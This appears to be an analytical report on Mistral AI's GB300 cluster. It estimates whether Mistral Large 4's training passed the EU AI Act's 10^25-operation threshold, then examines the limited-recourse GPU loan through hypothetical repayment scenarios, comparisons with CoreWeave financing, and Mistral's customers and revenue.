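A Grace Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Training reaches only part of that speed, because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for each other. Mixture-of-experts models usually reach a smaller share of it than dense models, since they move more data. The table shows how long 3,800 GPUs would take to perform 10^25 operations, a threshold in EU law, and how many they would perform in 90 days.

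| Arithmetic | Share of peak speed | Days to reach 10^25 | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20% | 61 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 35 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 30% | 20 | 4.4 × 10^25 |

*Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that Mistral did not give the length of the run, and describes each of the 3,800 chips as having two GPUs. Mistral's own announcement gives the figure in GPUs, but if Deutscher were right, every number of days in the table would be halved.

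The second method starts with the model:

Operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The usual rule of thumb is that training takes 6 operations per active parameter for each token. With 49 billion active parameters, each token takes 2.94 × 10^11 operations, so training passes 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens. Cornelißen gives 52 billion active parameters when the input and output layers are included, which lowers the figure to 32 trillion tokens.

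DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so either amount is plausible for Large 4. Its training compute would then be 4.4 × 10^24 or 1.06 × 10^25 operations, on either side of the threshold.

In the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Mistral disclosed that these attempts produced 33 billion tokens a day and that it trained on just under half of them. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six, so this stage used about 8 × 10^21 operations a day. 100 days of it would add only 8 percent of the threshold. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the first stage, when the model learned from a large body of text.

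Large 4 probably passed 10^25. The site had been training models for months before the October preview, and at the middle rate in the table, 15 trillion tokens would have taken the 3,800 GPUs only about 15 days. Mistral had little reason to stop training its largest model that early. But 90 full days at that rate would process 88 trillion tokens, far more than DeepSeek or Alibaba used, so the main run was probably shorter or less efficient. Mistral also needed time for experiments and smaller models. A total of one to two times the threshold fits this evidence best, but a figure slightly below it is possible.

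### What the EU AI Act requires above 10^25

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The total includes initial training, later training and the generation of synthetic data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of, for example, its abilities or number of users.

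The developer of a model with systemic risk has to:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce risks at the European level;
- report serious incidents;
- protect both the model and the hardware that holds it against theft and attack.

The last duty also covers the physical infrastructure, so it could affect security at the data center. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Mistral met its 2026 revenue target of €1 billion, the maximum would be €30 million. That would concern a lender less than an order to restrict or withdraw the model.

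Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. Large 4 might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because its license requires companies that sell access to hosted models to get separate permission from Mistral before using it commercially.

Mistral has published the number of GPUs and parameters, but not the length of the training run or the number of tokens. It has promised a detailed technical report, which may supply them. The Act also requires a public summary of the training data, but the standard form gives the amount of text only in broad ranges and would not show whether Mistral passed 34 trillion tokens.

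Some of Mistral's safety work resembles what the Act requires. Before it released the weights, the company had cybersecurity firms, selected partners and state authorities test a version with fewer restrictions. Mistral also reports that Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. But according to Cornelißen, the company acknowledged after the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and planned to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. Anyone who already has the weights can keep using the old version without the new safeguards.

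### How the cluster compares with the largest ones

The cluster is large by European standards. JUPITER, the public supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs of an older generation. Mistral's 13,800 GB300s have a combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic about 45 percent higher than JUPITER's.

The largest American clusters are much larger than Mistral's, and already were before it took out the loan. In October 2025 Amazon had nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips running in Project Rainier, which it built for Anthropic. Each chip is slower than a GB300, but together they have almost ten times the peak 16-bit speed of Mistral's 13,800 GB300s. xAI had about 200,000 GPUs in Memphis that year. Both companies were still expanding, so these are minimum figures for late 2026. Developers had also scheduled several sites of about 1,000 MW for 2026, including OpenAI's in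 Abilene, Texas. At full size, each would have more than twenty times the power of Bruyères-le-Châtel.

At 35 percent of peak 16-bit speed, all 13,800 GB300s would perform 10^25 operations in about ten days, so Mistral could train several models like Large 4 in a year and still have most of the machines free for customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 operations. A training run of that size would occupy all the GB300s for about sixteen months.

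A bigger cluster would not necessarily have put Large 4 ahead of other open models. DeepSeek and the developer of GLM-5.3 both scored higher on the Intelligence Index, even though American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best Nvidia chips. Mistral's training methods and data may matter more than its supply of GPUs in competing with these companies, but it also needs more computing power to compete with the leading closed models.

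## Borrowing against the chips

The March loan comes to about $60,000 for each of the 13,800 GPUs, or $4.3 million for a rack of 72. Mistral has to repay it with income from machines that lose value every year. The banks accepted a limited claim on the company, so they depend mainly on what the GPUs earn and, if those earnings fall short, on the GPUs' resale value.

### What is public about the loan

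Most of the detail comes from short notices by two law firms, Linklaters, which advised the banks, and Gide, which advised Mistral. Gide describes a loan in two parts, of about $720 million and €94 million. At the exchange rate in Mistral's announcement, the euro part is worth $108 million, which brings the total to about $830 million. Mistral probably pays Nvidia in dollars and French contractors in euros, which would explain the split.

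Both firms also advised on hedging, contracts that protect a borrower against changes in interest rates or currencies. Bank loans often have a floating rate, and each extra percentage point on $830 million costs $8.3 million in the first year. Mistral also faces currency risk if its customers pay in euros. At 8 percent over five years, the dollar tranche would cost about €157 million a year, and a 10 percent fall in the euro would add €17 million. Neither firm specifies which of these risks Mistral hedged.

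Linklaters calls the deal the first limited recourse financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe. Nscale, which is building a data center at Narvik in Norway, took out an earlier large loan for AI computing, a $1.4 billion term loan in February, according to Particle.news' *Nscale Secures $790 Million for Norway AI Data Center Expansion*. Linklaters can still be right if Nscale's lenders had a fuller claim on the company.

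Linklaters also describes all seven lenders as commercial banks, but Bpifrance is a state investment bank. Caisse des Dépôts, a French state institution, is a major shareholder in Bpifrance and controls the parent of La Banque Postale. Public policy may therefore have influenced at least two of the lenders. Caisse des Dépôts later bought computing capacity from Mistral.

Most of the loan's conditions are still private:

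| Term | What is public |
|---|---|
| Interest rate | Nothing |
| Length and repayment schedule | Nothing |
| Each bank's share | Nothing; the average is $119 million |
| Borrower | Gide names Mistral AI and mentions no project company |
| Mistral's own contribution | No amount, but Gide describes the loan as contributing to the purchase, so Mistral may be paying part of it |
| Guarantees and security | Only that recourse is limited |
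| Customers for the capacity | Gide names Nvidia, without an amount or a period |

### How such a loan usually works

The features below are general practice, and only the limited recourse and the hedging advice have been confirmed for Mistral's loan. Much of the detail comes from CoreWeave, which must publish its main loan agreements because its shares trade on Nasdaq.

1. **Project company.** The parent sets up a subsidiary that borrows the money and owns the GPUs. This keeps the GPUs and their income apart from the parent's other debts if the parent goes bankrupt. For a loan it signed on 30 March, the day Mistral announced its own, CoreWeave (2026) used a subsidiary called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII.

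2. **Capacity contract.** A customer agrees to pay for computing over several years whether or not it uses it, an arrangement called take-or-pay. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin considers such contracts with creditworthy customers central to this kind of lending. They can be weaker than they look. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) advises lenders to check every clause, because refunds for poor service can eat into the promised income and some customers can cancel without giving a reason.

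3. **Checks on the technology.** Engineers working for the banks check that the hall has enough power and cooling and that the racks perform as promised. The banks then usually release the money in stages as equipment arrives. They rarely pay for all of it. CoreWeave's loans finance between 60 and 90 percent of the equipment cost, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, a reading of seven loan agreements. If Mistral's banks covered 70 to 90 percent, the company would have to find another $92 million to $356 million.

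4. **Security.** The project company pledges its GPUs, contracts and bank accounts, and the parent pledges its shares in the project company. CoreWeave's loan of May 2026 includes both pledges, as Boardroom Alpha's copy of the filing shows. The shares let the banks take over a working business with its customers, which is usually worth more than a hall full of used GPUs.

5. **Controlled accounts.** Customers pay into an account that the lenders supervise. The money typically goes to running costs, then interest and principal, then a reserve, and only then to the owner. The reserve often holds about six months of loan payments.

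6. **Cover ratio.** Lenders divide the cash left after running costs by the interest and principal due in the same period. CoreWeave's August 2026 loan requires a ratio of at least 1.35, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). With payments of $208 million a year, that would mean $281 million in cash. If the ratio falls too low, lenders usually stop payments to the owner first and can later declare a default.

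7. **Default.** The banks can use the reserve, demand the whole loan back, bring in another operator, or sell the business or its GPUs. BCLP (2026), another law firm, asks whether lenders can keep a project running if its customer, owner or operator fails. At Bruyères-le-Châtel Mistral owns and operates the GPUs and is also a major user, so a single failure could affect all of these roles.

Limited-recourse loans can carry very different guarantees from the borrower's parent company. The parent may guarantee the loan only until the machines work, only up to a certain amount, or for the whole life of the loan. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave guarantees nearly all its project loans. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 is an exception.

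A chip supplier can also support the loan. Clifford Chance describes manufacturers that guarantee part of the rent customers owe, and notes that Nvidia has invested in the cloud company Lambda, sold it chips and then rented computing capacity back from it. Gide's notice suggests a similar arrangement at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Nvidia would be a very reliable customer, but its payments would give a lender little evidence that anyone else wants the capacity, since Nvidia also gains from selling the chips and owns shares in Mistral.

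### What other borrowers pay

CoreWeave is the best comparison because it has repeatedly borrowed against the same kind of machines. Most of its loans have a floating rate, set at a fixed margin above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars. CoreWeave published the terms of its 2026 loans. Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* gives the terms of an earlier loan, and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) covers the latest. Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026) gives the expected yield on the latest loan.

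| Date | Amount | Interest | Customers | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 4% | OpenAI | Until August 2030 | Pulse 2.0 |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed | Meta | Until March 2032 | CoreWeave |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.5% | Two large companies with ratings below investment grade | About 5.5 years | CoreWeave |
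| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.5% | A mix, with contracts averaging three years | About 5 years | CoreWeave |
| December 2026 | $4.3 billion | 7% to 7.5% expected | Meta | 6 years | EconoTimes, Cape Fear Advisors |

The customers appear to explain most of the difference. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), Meta's contracts behind the March loan are worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the amount borrowed. Moody's rated that loan A3, well within investment grade, even though CoreWeave didn't guarantee it. Two months later, CoreWeave guaranteed a loan backed by weaker customers and paid twice the margin. Moody's rated that loan Ba2, a grade it defines as speculative.

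Other lenders have made similar deals. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a loan for chips that Microsoft will lease. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%* puts the margin for Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, at less than half CoreWeave's in August, so a European borrower does not necessarily pay more.

Mistral's $830 million loan is a tenth the size of CoreWeave's March loan, and its rate could fall anywhere in this range. A long contract with Nvidia would suggest a rate at the low end. Mistral's plan to use the cluster for its own models suggests a higher one, especially since the company is unlikely to make a profit soon, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center*. Bpifrance's involvement may have lowered the rate, so a purely private group of banks might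 not offer the same terms.

Mistral's loan may have been new for Europe, but three of its banks have lent against GPUs elsewhere. MUFG and Crédit Agricole had already taken part in CoreWeave's July 2025 loan, and MUFG helped structure CoreWeave's March 2026 loan. Natixis later joined a loan of up to $3.1 billion to Zankore, a company building Nvidia clusters in Southeast Asia, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

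### A hypothetical repayment

This example is hypothetical, since Mistral's real terms are private. Suppose it repays $830 million over five years at 8 percent, in equal annual payments, and rents out all 13,800 GPUs. With an interest rate *r* and *n* years:

Annual payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) = $208 million

The GPUs provide 120.9 million hours of computing a year. The loan costs $1.72 per paid GPU-hour if customers pay for every hour, and $2.46 if they pay for 70 percent of them.

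Now suppose that the rental price starts at $3.50 and falls by 20 percent a year, with 70 percent of the hours sold:

| Year | Price per GPU-hour | Income | Income divided by loan payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.50 | $296 million | 1.42 |
| 2 | $2.80 | $237 million | 1.14 |
| 3 | $2.24 | $190 million | 0.91 |
| 4 | $1.79 | $152 million | 0.73 |
| 5 | $1.43 | $121 million | 0.58 |

In year three, income no longer covers the payment. Saving the surplus from the first two years would not make up the shortfall, because income over the five years totals $996 million and the payments total $1,039 million.

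That calculation excludes running costs. If the hall, electricity, staff and repairs cost $50 million a year, the shortfall would begin in year two. The ratio in year one would be 1.18, below the 1.35 minimum in CoreWeave's August loan.

A long contract changes the result. If one customer rented all the GPUs for five years at a fixed $2.74 an hour, whether or not it used them, the project's income after the same running costs would be 1.35 times its loan payments every year. That price is well below the $3.50 at which the first version of the example started. This is why a lender should ask for the capacity contracts before anything else.

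If Mistral kept half of the GPUs for training, customers would have to pay $3.44 for every available hour on the other half just to cover the loan payment. If they paid less, Mistral would have to make up the difference by paying rent to the project from its other income. Training may be a sensible use of the machines, but the banks would then be relying on Mistral's software sales and investors for repayment.

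The interest rate matters less than one might expect. The next table repeats the calculation with rates from CoreWeave's loans. In March, CoreWeave's lenders offered either SOFR plus 2.25 percent or a fixed 5.9 percent, which suggests a benchmark of about 3.65 percent. The last two rows use that benchmark.

| Interest rate | Comparable loan | Annual payment | Price needed at 70% use |
|---|---|---|---|
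| 5.9% | CoreWeave, March 2026 | $197 million | $2.32 |
| 7.25% | CoreWeave, December 2026 (middle of the expected range) | $204 million | $2.41 |
| 8.15% | CoreWeave, May 2026 | $209 million | $2.47 |
| 9.15% | CoreWeave, August 2026 | $214 million | $2.53 |

The annual payment on the most expensive of these loans is only 9 percent higher than on the cheapest. Shortening the loan from five years to four, still at 8 percent, raises the payment by 21 percent, and Mistral would need $2.96 an hour. A longer loan has lower annual payments, but it leaves the banks relying on older chips as collateral.

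### How fast GPUs lose value

The 20 percent annual fall in the example is an assumption, and the evidence on real prices is mixed. In June 2025 Amazon cut its on-demand price for the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, by 44 percent, from about $12 to $7 per GPU-hour. Amazon had introduced the machines two years earlier, so the cut works out to about 25 percent a year. At that rate the example still fails in year three.

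Yet in November 2025 CoreWeave told investors that a customer had renewed a large H100 contract within 5 percent of the original price. In January 2026 Amazon raised its price for reserved blocks of the newer H200 by about 15 percent. If prices fell by only 2 or 3 percent a year, the $3.50 in the example would cover the loan payments for all five years. Before running costs, it would still cover them if prices fell by up to a little over 8 percent a year.

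These prices are hard to compare. Amazon's on-demand price is for customers who can leave at any time, and few large customers pay it. CoreWeave chose to publicize its renewal, which may not be typical. A lender to Mistral would want recent quotes for GB300s in Europe, for contracts of the size and length Mistral sells.

GPUs lose value mainly because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity, and seldom because they wear out. CoreWeave has already tested a rack of Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Mistral's GB300s. Once competitors have enough Vera Rubin chips, customers will expect to pay less for a GB300.

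An older GPU can still earn money long after its rent has fallen too low to repay the loan, though, because its electricity costs so little. A GB300 with its share of the rack and cooling uses about 2.3 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents an hour at the electricity price of €42 per megawatt-hour used earlier. In a default, the banks would probably do better to keep the machines running and accept later repayment than to remove and sell them.

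Companies also disagree about how long GPUs last. CoreWeave depreciates its GPUs over six years. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, and the investor Michael Burry has argued for two or three. Depreciating $830 million of equipment over six years results in an expense of $138 million a year, compared with $277 million over three. A shorter period can turn a reported profit into a loss, though it doesn't change the cash available to the banks.

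Resale value matters most if the project fails early. If each GPU costs $60,000 and the banks lend the full amount on the terms in the example, Mistral would still owe about $38,800 per GPU after two years. If resale prices had fallen by 20 percent a year, each GPU would be worth $38,400, almost enough to repay the debt. With a 30 percent annual fall, it would be worth $29,400, and the banks would lose about a quarter of what they were owed, plus the cost of removing and selling the machines. They would lose less if Mistral had paid part of the purchase price itself.

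Contracts can protect a lender from falling prices, but they may be getting shorter. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, reports that rental agreements of one to three years have become much rarer as more suppliers enter the market. It compares this with liquefied natural gas, where buyers once had to sign long, rigid contracts but got better terms as supply grew. Some customers still commit for several years, as CoreWeave's loans show.

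### Warnings and the lenders' reply

Investors were worried about AI debt months before Mistral's loan. By November 2025, an Oracle bond had lost about 8 percent of its value since October, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). The annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had risen to 0.8 percent of the amount insured, the highest in about two years. Oracle borrows on its general credit and on a much larger scale, so this is evidence of how investors felt about AI debt in general more than about loans like Mistral's.

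The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that AI companies were relying more on borrowed money, so a sharp fall in their value could cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders. Mistral's loan is far too small to affect that wider risk. But a general fall would probably reduce rental prices, resale values and Mistral's ability to sell new shares all at once.

The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, is considering lending about €1 billion for Mistral's €3 billion program of GPU capacity in France and Sweden. On its project page, *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026), the bank attributes Europe's low investment in AI computing partly to uncertain demand and doubts about how long the equipment will be useful. In July, the bank was appraising the project and its board had not approved the loan. If the board approves it, public lenders will carry more of the risk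 in Mistral's expansion.

Borrowing had become harder by the autumn. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, report that lenders to an Anthropic-backed project in Norway were nervous and that the debt carried high interest rates. One likely reason is that the developer, Volta, has a lease on the site that outlasts its agreement with Anthropic. The lease runs for sixteen years and the agreement for six, according to The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (2026), so Volta would still owe ten years of rent if Anthropic left after six years. Mistral would face a smaller version of this problem if its lease with Eclairion outlasts its customers' contracts.

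CoreWeave's borrowing costs have risen too. Its new loan for the Meta contract should cost over a percentage point more than the fixed rate it got in March, although the new loan covers a larger share of the equipment and the benchmark may have moved. In November its chief executive, Michael Intrator, ruled out raising more unsecured debt at current yields. Mistral borrowed in March, before borrowing costs rose, and may have to pay more for its next loans.

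Lenders reply that they are financing contracts with known customers and have several ways to get their money back. Societe Generale's *Financing the Rise of Neoclouds to Power the AI Boom* calls GPU cloud companies an emerging asset class that will grow quickly. Clifford Chance describes lenders who monitor a cluster's performance as it runs and can stop lending or demand early repayment if it falls short. CoreWeave argues that its August loan, which lasts about two years longer than the customer contracts behind it, proves lenders' confidence in the long-term value of GPUs.

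CoreWeave and the banks gain from more of this lending, so their optimism is not independent evidence. The margin on the August loan was also one percentage point higher than on the May loan, so the lenders charged for the risk that customers would not renew.

The repayment record is stronger evidence. CoreWeave repaid $1.06 billion on its three oldest project loans in the third quarter of 2026, Cape Fear Advisors found. A delay does not necessarily end a contract, either. When one of CoreWeave's data centers was late in 2025, the customer agreed to extend the contract, and CoreWeave kept the contract's full value, according to Fortune (2025).

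The principal that CoreWeave has to repay in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion during that same quarter. GPU lending is only a few years old, and demand for computing has been strong for almost all of that time. Nobody yet knows how much lenders would recover if many borrowers had to sell GPUs at once.

### Borrowing compared with selling shares

The September share sale, which valued Mistral at over €21 billion, was more than four times the size of the loan. It was the largest equity round by a European technology company, according to Mistral's lawyers, Orrick (2026). EQT's Scaleup Europe Fund and the existing investor PSG Equity led it alongside Samsung.

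The rise in Mistral's value makes the loan look cheap in hindsight. Investors valued the company at €11.7 billion in September 2025. If Mistral had sold €722 million of new shares at that valuation instead of borrowing, the buyers would have received 5.8 percent of the company. By September 2026 their stake would have been worth about €1.05 billion, a gain of more than €300 million at the other owners' expense. Six months of interest on the loan at 8 percent would have cost about €29 million.

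If Mistral's value had fallen, selling shares would have been the better choice. Mistral could not have known in March how the September sale would go, so the comparison doesn't prove that the loan was the right decision at the time.

Project loans also leave much of a computing business's costs uncovered. CoreWeave's debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but only $8.0 billion went through its project companies. The rest came through the parent company and its equipment suppliers, and paid for CoreWeave's share of the equipment, among other things. Mistral must also pay for its share of equipment, as well as salaries and research that no bank would finance with GPUs as collateral, and money from shareholders suits these costs better.

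The €3 billion doesn't automatically make the March loan safer. With limited recourse, the banks can claim Mistral's own cash only as far as the company guaranteed the loan, and that guarantee, if it exists, is private. Mistral has a strong practical reason to keep paying, since it could lose the cluster on which it trains its models if it defaults. The banks can take some comfort from that, but the share sale is security for them only if the loan agreement gives them a claim on the money.

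## Finding customers for the computing capacity

Customers who must pay for the GPUs whether or not they use them would protect the lenders best. But Mistral also wants the GPUs for its own research. Linklaters lists three uses for Bruyères-le-Châtel: training Mistral's models, training customers' models, and inference. Mistral has not published how it divides the GPUs among these uses.

### Train, sell tokens or lease

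When Mistral trains its own models, it gives up the rent it could charge for the GPUs. The 3,800 GPUs it used for Mistral Large 4 would bring in $29 million if leased out for 90 days at $3.50 per GPU per hour, the starting price in the repayment example. A good model can earn that back through licenses and subscriptions, and without new models Mistral would soon have little to sell. But a lender can't know in advance which models will succeed.

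If Mistral sells inference by the token, a GPU's hourly income is the number of tokens sold multiplied by the price per token. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, Mistral would have to sell 1.75 million tokens an hour from each GPU, or nearly 490 a second around the clock, to match a rent of $3.50 an hour. A busy GPU serving many users at once can handle far more than that, so selling tokens can bring in more than leasing the GPU. When demand is low, it brings in less, and Mistral bears the loss.

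Some customers pay extra for Mistral's Priority Tier, which offers 99.9 percent uptime. That allows just under nine hours of interruptions a year. Mistral compensates customers if it misses the target, so it has to keep spare GPUs ready. In August, it also announced that it would host other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral can then earn money from its GPUs even if customers prefer a rival's model.

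Leasing whole machines gives the steadiest income, because the customer bears the risk of not using them fully. But Mistral gives up the chance to earn more by selling tokens, and its researchers cannot use those machines until the lease ends.

Mistral's forecast for its Swedish site is the best public guide to what it expects to earn from computing. The Financial Times' *Mistral raises $830mn to build Nvidia-powered AI centres in Europe* reports that Mensch expects the €1.2 billion, 23 MW site to bring in more than €2 billion over five years, or about €1.67 for every euro invested. At the same ratio, $830 million would bring in $1.38 billion. Loan payments and running costs in the repayment example total $1.29 billion over five years, so Mistral could cover them, but with a cover ratio of only 1.09. The comparison is rough because the Swedish budget may include more than chips and Mensch's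 revenue figure is a minimum.

### Nvidia as a customer

Nvidia, which supplies the chips, will also use some of the computing capacity, a detail most coverage of the loan missed. The evidence is a single clause from Gide, Mistral's lawyers, who wrote that the capacity will "notably be made available to Nvidia in relation to the Nvidia Blackwell Architecture".

"Notably" is probably a translation of the French *notamment*, which often means "among others". If so, Nvidia is one of several users and not necessarily the largest. Gide does not give the type of contract, its price or length, or Nvidia's share of the capacity. Linklaters does not mention Nvidia as a customer, nor did Nvidia itself when it described Mistral's sites in June.

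There are at least three possible explanations:

- **A lease.** Nvidia sometimes rents computing from the companies that buy its chips, as it did from Lambda. It also resells capacity. Anthropic signed a $35 billion contract with Nvidia for computing at a Texas site that Hut 8 is developing and Nvidia leases, according to *Financement circulaire de l'IA*.
- **A marketplace.** In 2025 NVIDIA included Mistral among the companies planning to offer GPUs through DGX Cloud Lepton, a service where developers can find computing from many providers. A listing there would not guarantee any income.
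- **Joint research.** In March 2026, the month of the loan, NVIDIA announced that it would develop a base model with Mistral and train it on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's own cloud service. Nvidia has run parts of that service in other companies' data centers, so it could use Bruyères-le-Châtel too. In October Mistral described the joint model as still in development.

A lease seems most likely, perhaps for the joint model, because lawyers summarizing a loan had little reason to mention a marketplace listing. This argument is weak, and the public evidence does not settle the question or show whether Nvidia's payments back the loan.

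To cover the loan payments and running costs in the repayment example on its own, Nvidia would need to lease about 8,400 GPUs, or 61 percent of the order, at a fixed $3.50 per GPU per hour. A lender should ask how much Nvidia must pay if it uses none of the capacity, and for how long.

### What Microsoft agreed to buy

On 21 July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a "multibillion-dollar agreement" to expand AI infrastructure in Europe. News outlets described it very differently. In *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that Microsoft would "bankroll" much of Mistral's expansion. In *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*, Hsiao (2026) described a decision to "pour billions" into it. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar'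 deal for Mistral's AI computing power* presented the agreement as a deal to use Mistral's computers.

The companies' statement supports the last reading. In their summary, Microsoft and Mistral wrote that Microsoft "will leverage Mistral's expanded Europe-based GPU infrastructure" to develop AI and deliver its cloud services. Dastin reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, confirmed the deal included no new stake in Mistral. Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Microsoft also stayed out of the September share sale.

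Microsoft is therefore paying to use computers. It could still help finance them if it pays in advance or Mistral borrows against the contract, but the companies have not disclosed either arrangement.

The agreement concerns capacity beyond what the March loan financed. The banks financed GB300s, while Mistral is now adding thousands of newer Vera Rubin GPUs. These may go to the Borlänge site, which is due to use Vera Rubin chips. Dastin reports that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, will be able to use Mistral's data centers in France. Some of their work could therefore run at Bruyères-le-Châtel, but nothing public shows that Microsoft has committed to pay for the GB300s there.

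The companies left out most of what a lender would need to know. BTW Media notes that they did not give the capacity in megawatts, the locations or the delivery dates, or say who owns the machines or who pays if they sit idle. Even the number of GPUs is unclear. The joint statement gives "thousands", while Nvidia refers to tens of thousands, possibly because it also counts chips for Microsoft's own European sites.

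"Multibillion" should mean at least $2 billion. At the income per megawatt that Mensch expects in Sweden, $2 billion would pay for about 20 MW over five years. The real contract could be several times larger.

The agreement also covers software. Microsoft now offers two of Mistral's models, Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, through Foundry, its service for building AI applications. The companies plan to sell together, pay for customers' trial projects and offer Azure credits. These arrangements may increase Mistral's software revenue, but they are separate from the purchase of computing. Customers who ran the models on Microsoft's machines or their own would not use Mistral's data center capacity.

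### Selling capacity before it exists

In August, Mistral began selling European Compute Units. Buyers commit to several years of spending and receive access to computing capacity that Mistral builds. Mistral says they can spend the units on any product in Mistral Compute and adjust the mix as their needs change.

ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM made the first commitments. These last about five years and don't allow early exit, Stanciuc reported, citing Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix. Those terms broadly bind the buyers, but Mistral's plan to build up to 1 GW (1,000 MW) by 2030 is only an aim.

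Neither Mistral nor the buyers gave the price of a unit, the number sold or the amount of computing each provides. Rodolphe Saadé, chief executive of the shipping group CMA CGM, spoke mainly about Mistral's software, which thousands of the group's employees already use. Luis Maroto, chief executive of the travel technology company Amadeus, spoke about the confidence businesses need before making long commitments, but gave no figure for Amadeus's own.

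The commitments would help support 200 MW by the end of 2027 and 1 GW by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI wants to build 1 gigawatt of European compute by 2030*. At the Swedish site's cost of €52 million per megawatt, 1 GW would cost about €52 billion. That is close to Jensen Huang's estimate and more than seventeen times what Mistral raised in September.

Mistral would have to borrow much of that money, and lenders would want to see contracts. Combining several customers' commitments makes sense, since few European companies need a whole data center. But at the income Mensch expects in Sweden, customers would have to spend about €87 billion to fill 1 GW for five years. The five buyers have probably committed no more than a small part of that.

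A buyer also takes risks. If computing gets cheaper, it may have to keep paying the old price, and if construction is late, it may have to rent elsewhere in the meantime. Before signing, a customer should find out:

- when Mistral has to deliver, and what it pays if it is late;
- which generation of GPU a unit buys, or how Mistral adjusts the unit for faster chips;
- whether the customer can transfer or resell units it does not need;
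- what happens to the units if Mistral fails.

The last question matters most if customers pay before delivery. Stanciuc says they are committing money now, but Mistral has not said when they pay. A customer that pays in advance is in effect lending to Mistral, probably without the claim on the GPUs that the banks have.

The units' flexibility is a disadvantage for a lender. The units give access to Mistral's infrastructure in general, so a bank financing one site needs to know which customers' payments will go to that site.

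### How much Mistral earns

The public figures for 2025 are for Mistral's annual recurring revenue, not its actual revenue for the year. Annual recurring revenue rose from $20 million to over $400 million in the year to February 2026, and was €300 million in September 2025, according to Maddyness. These figures suggest that actual revenue for 2025 was very roughly $200 million.

Reports differ on Mistral's revenue target for 2026. In January Mensch said that Mistral "should cross a billion by the end of the year", which AFP's *French AI firm Mistral expects Ksh.150 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026) reported as more than €1 billion in revenue during 2026. In February he told the Financial Times that Mistral was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year.

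The second target is much easier to meet, because recurring revenue projects the latest contracts over a full year. If Mistral's recurring revenue rose steadily from $400 million in February to $1 billion in December, its actual revenue for 2026 would be about $650 million, or €560 million.

In the latest statement, from 8 September, Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that the company was on track for the $1 billion in recurring revenue, but they report no current figure. To reach that from February's level, Mistral would have to grow by almost 10 percent a month. The published figures for September 2025 and February 2026 imply growth of less than 3 percent a month, although they may not measure quite the same thing.

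Mistral has not published how much of its revenue comes from computing. The share was probably close to zero in 2025, because the first outside customers for Mistral Compute arrived in March 2026. In January, Maddyness listed model licenses and chatbot subscriptions as Mistral's main sources of revenue and did not mention computing. Even in the first year of the repayment example, the 13,800 GPUs would bring in $296 million with 70 percent of their hours sold. Computing could therefore be an important part of the $1 billion, but most of that revenue would still have to come from other sources.

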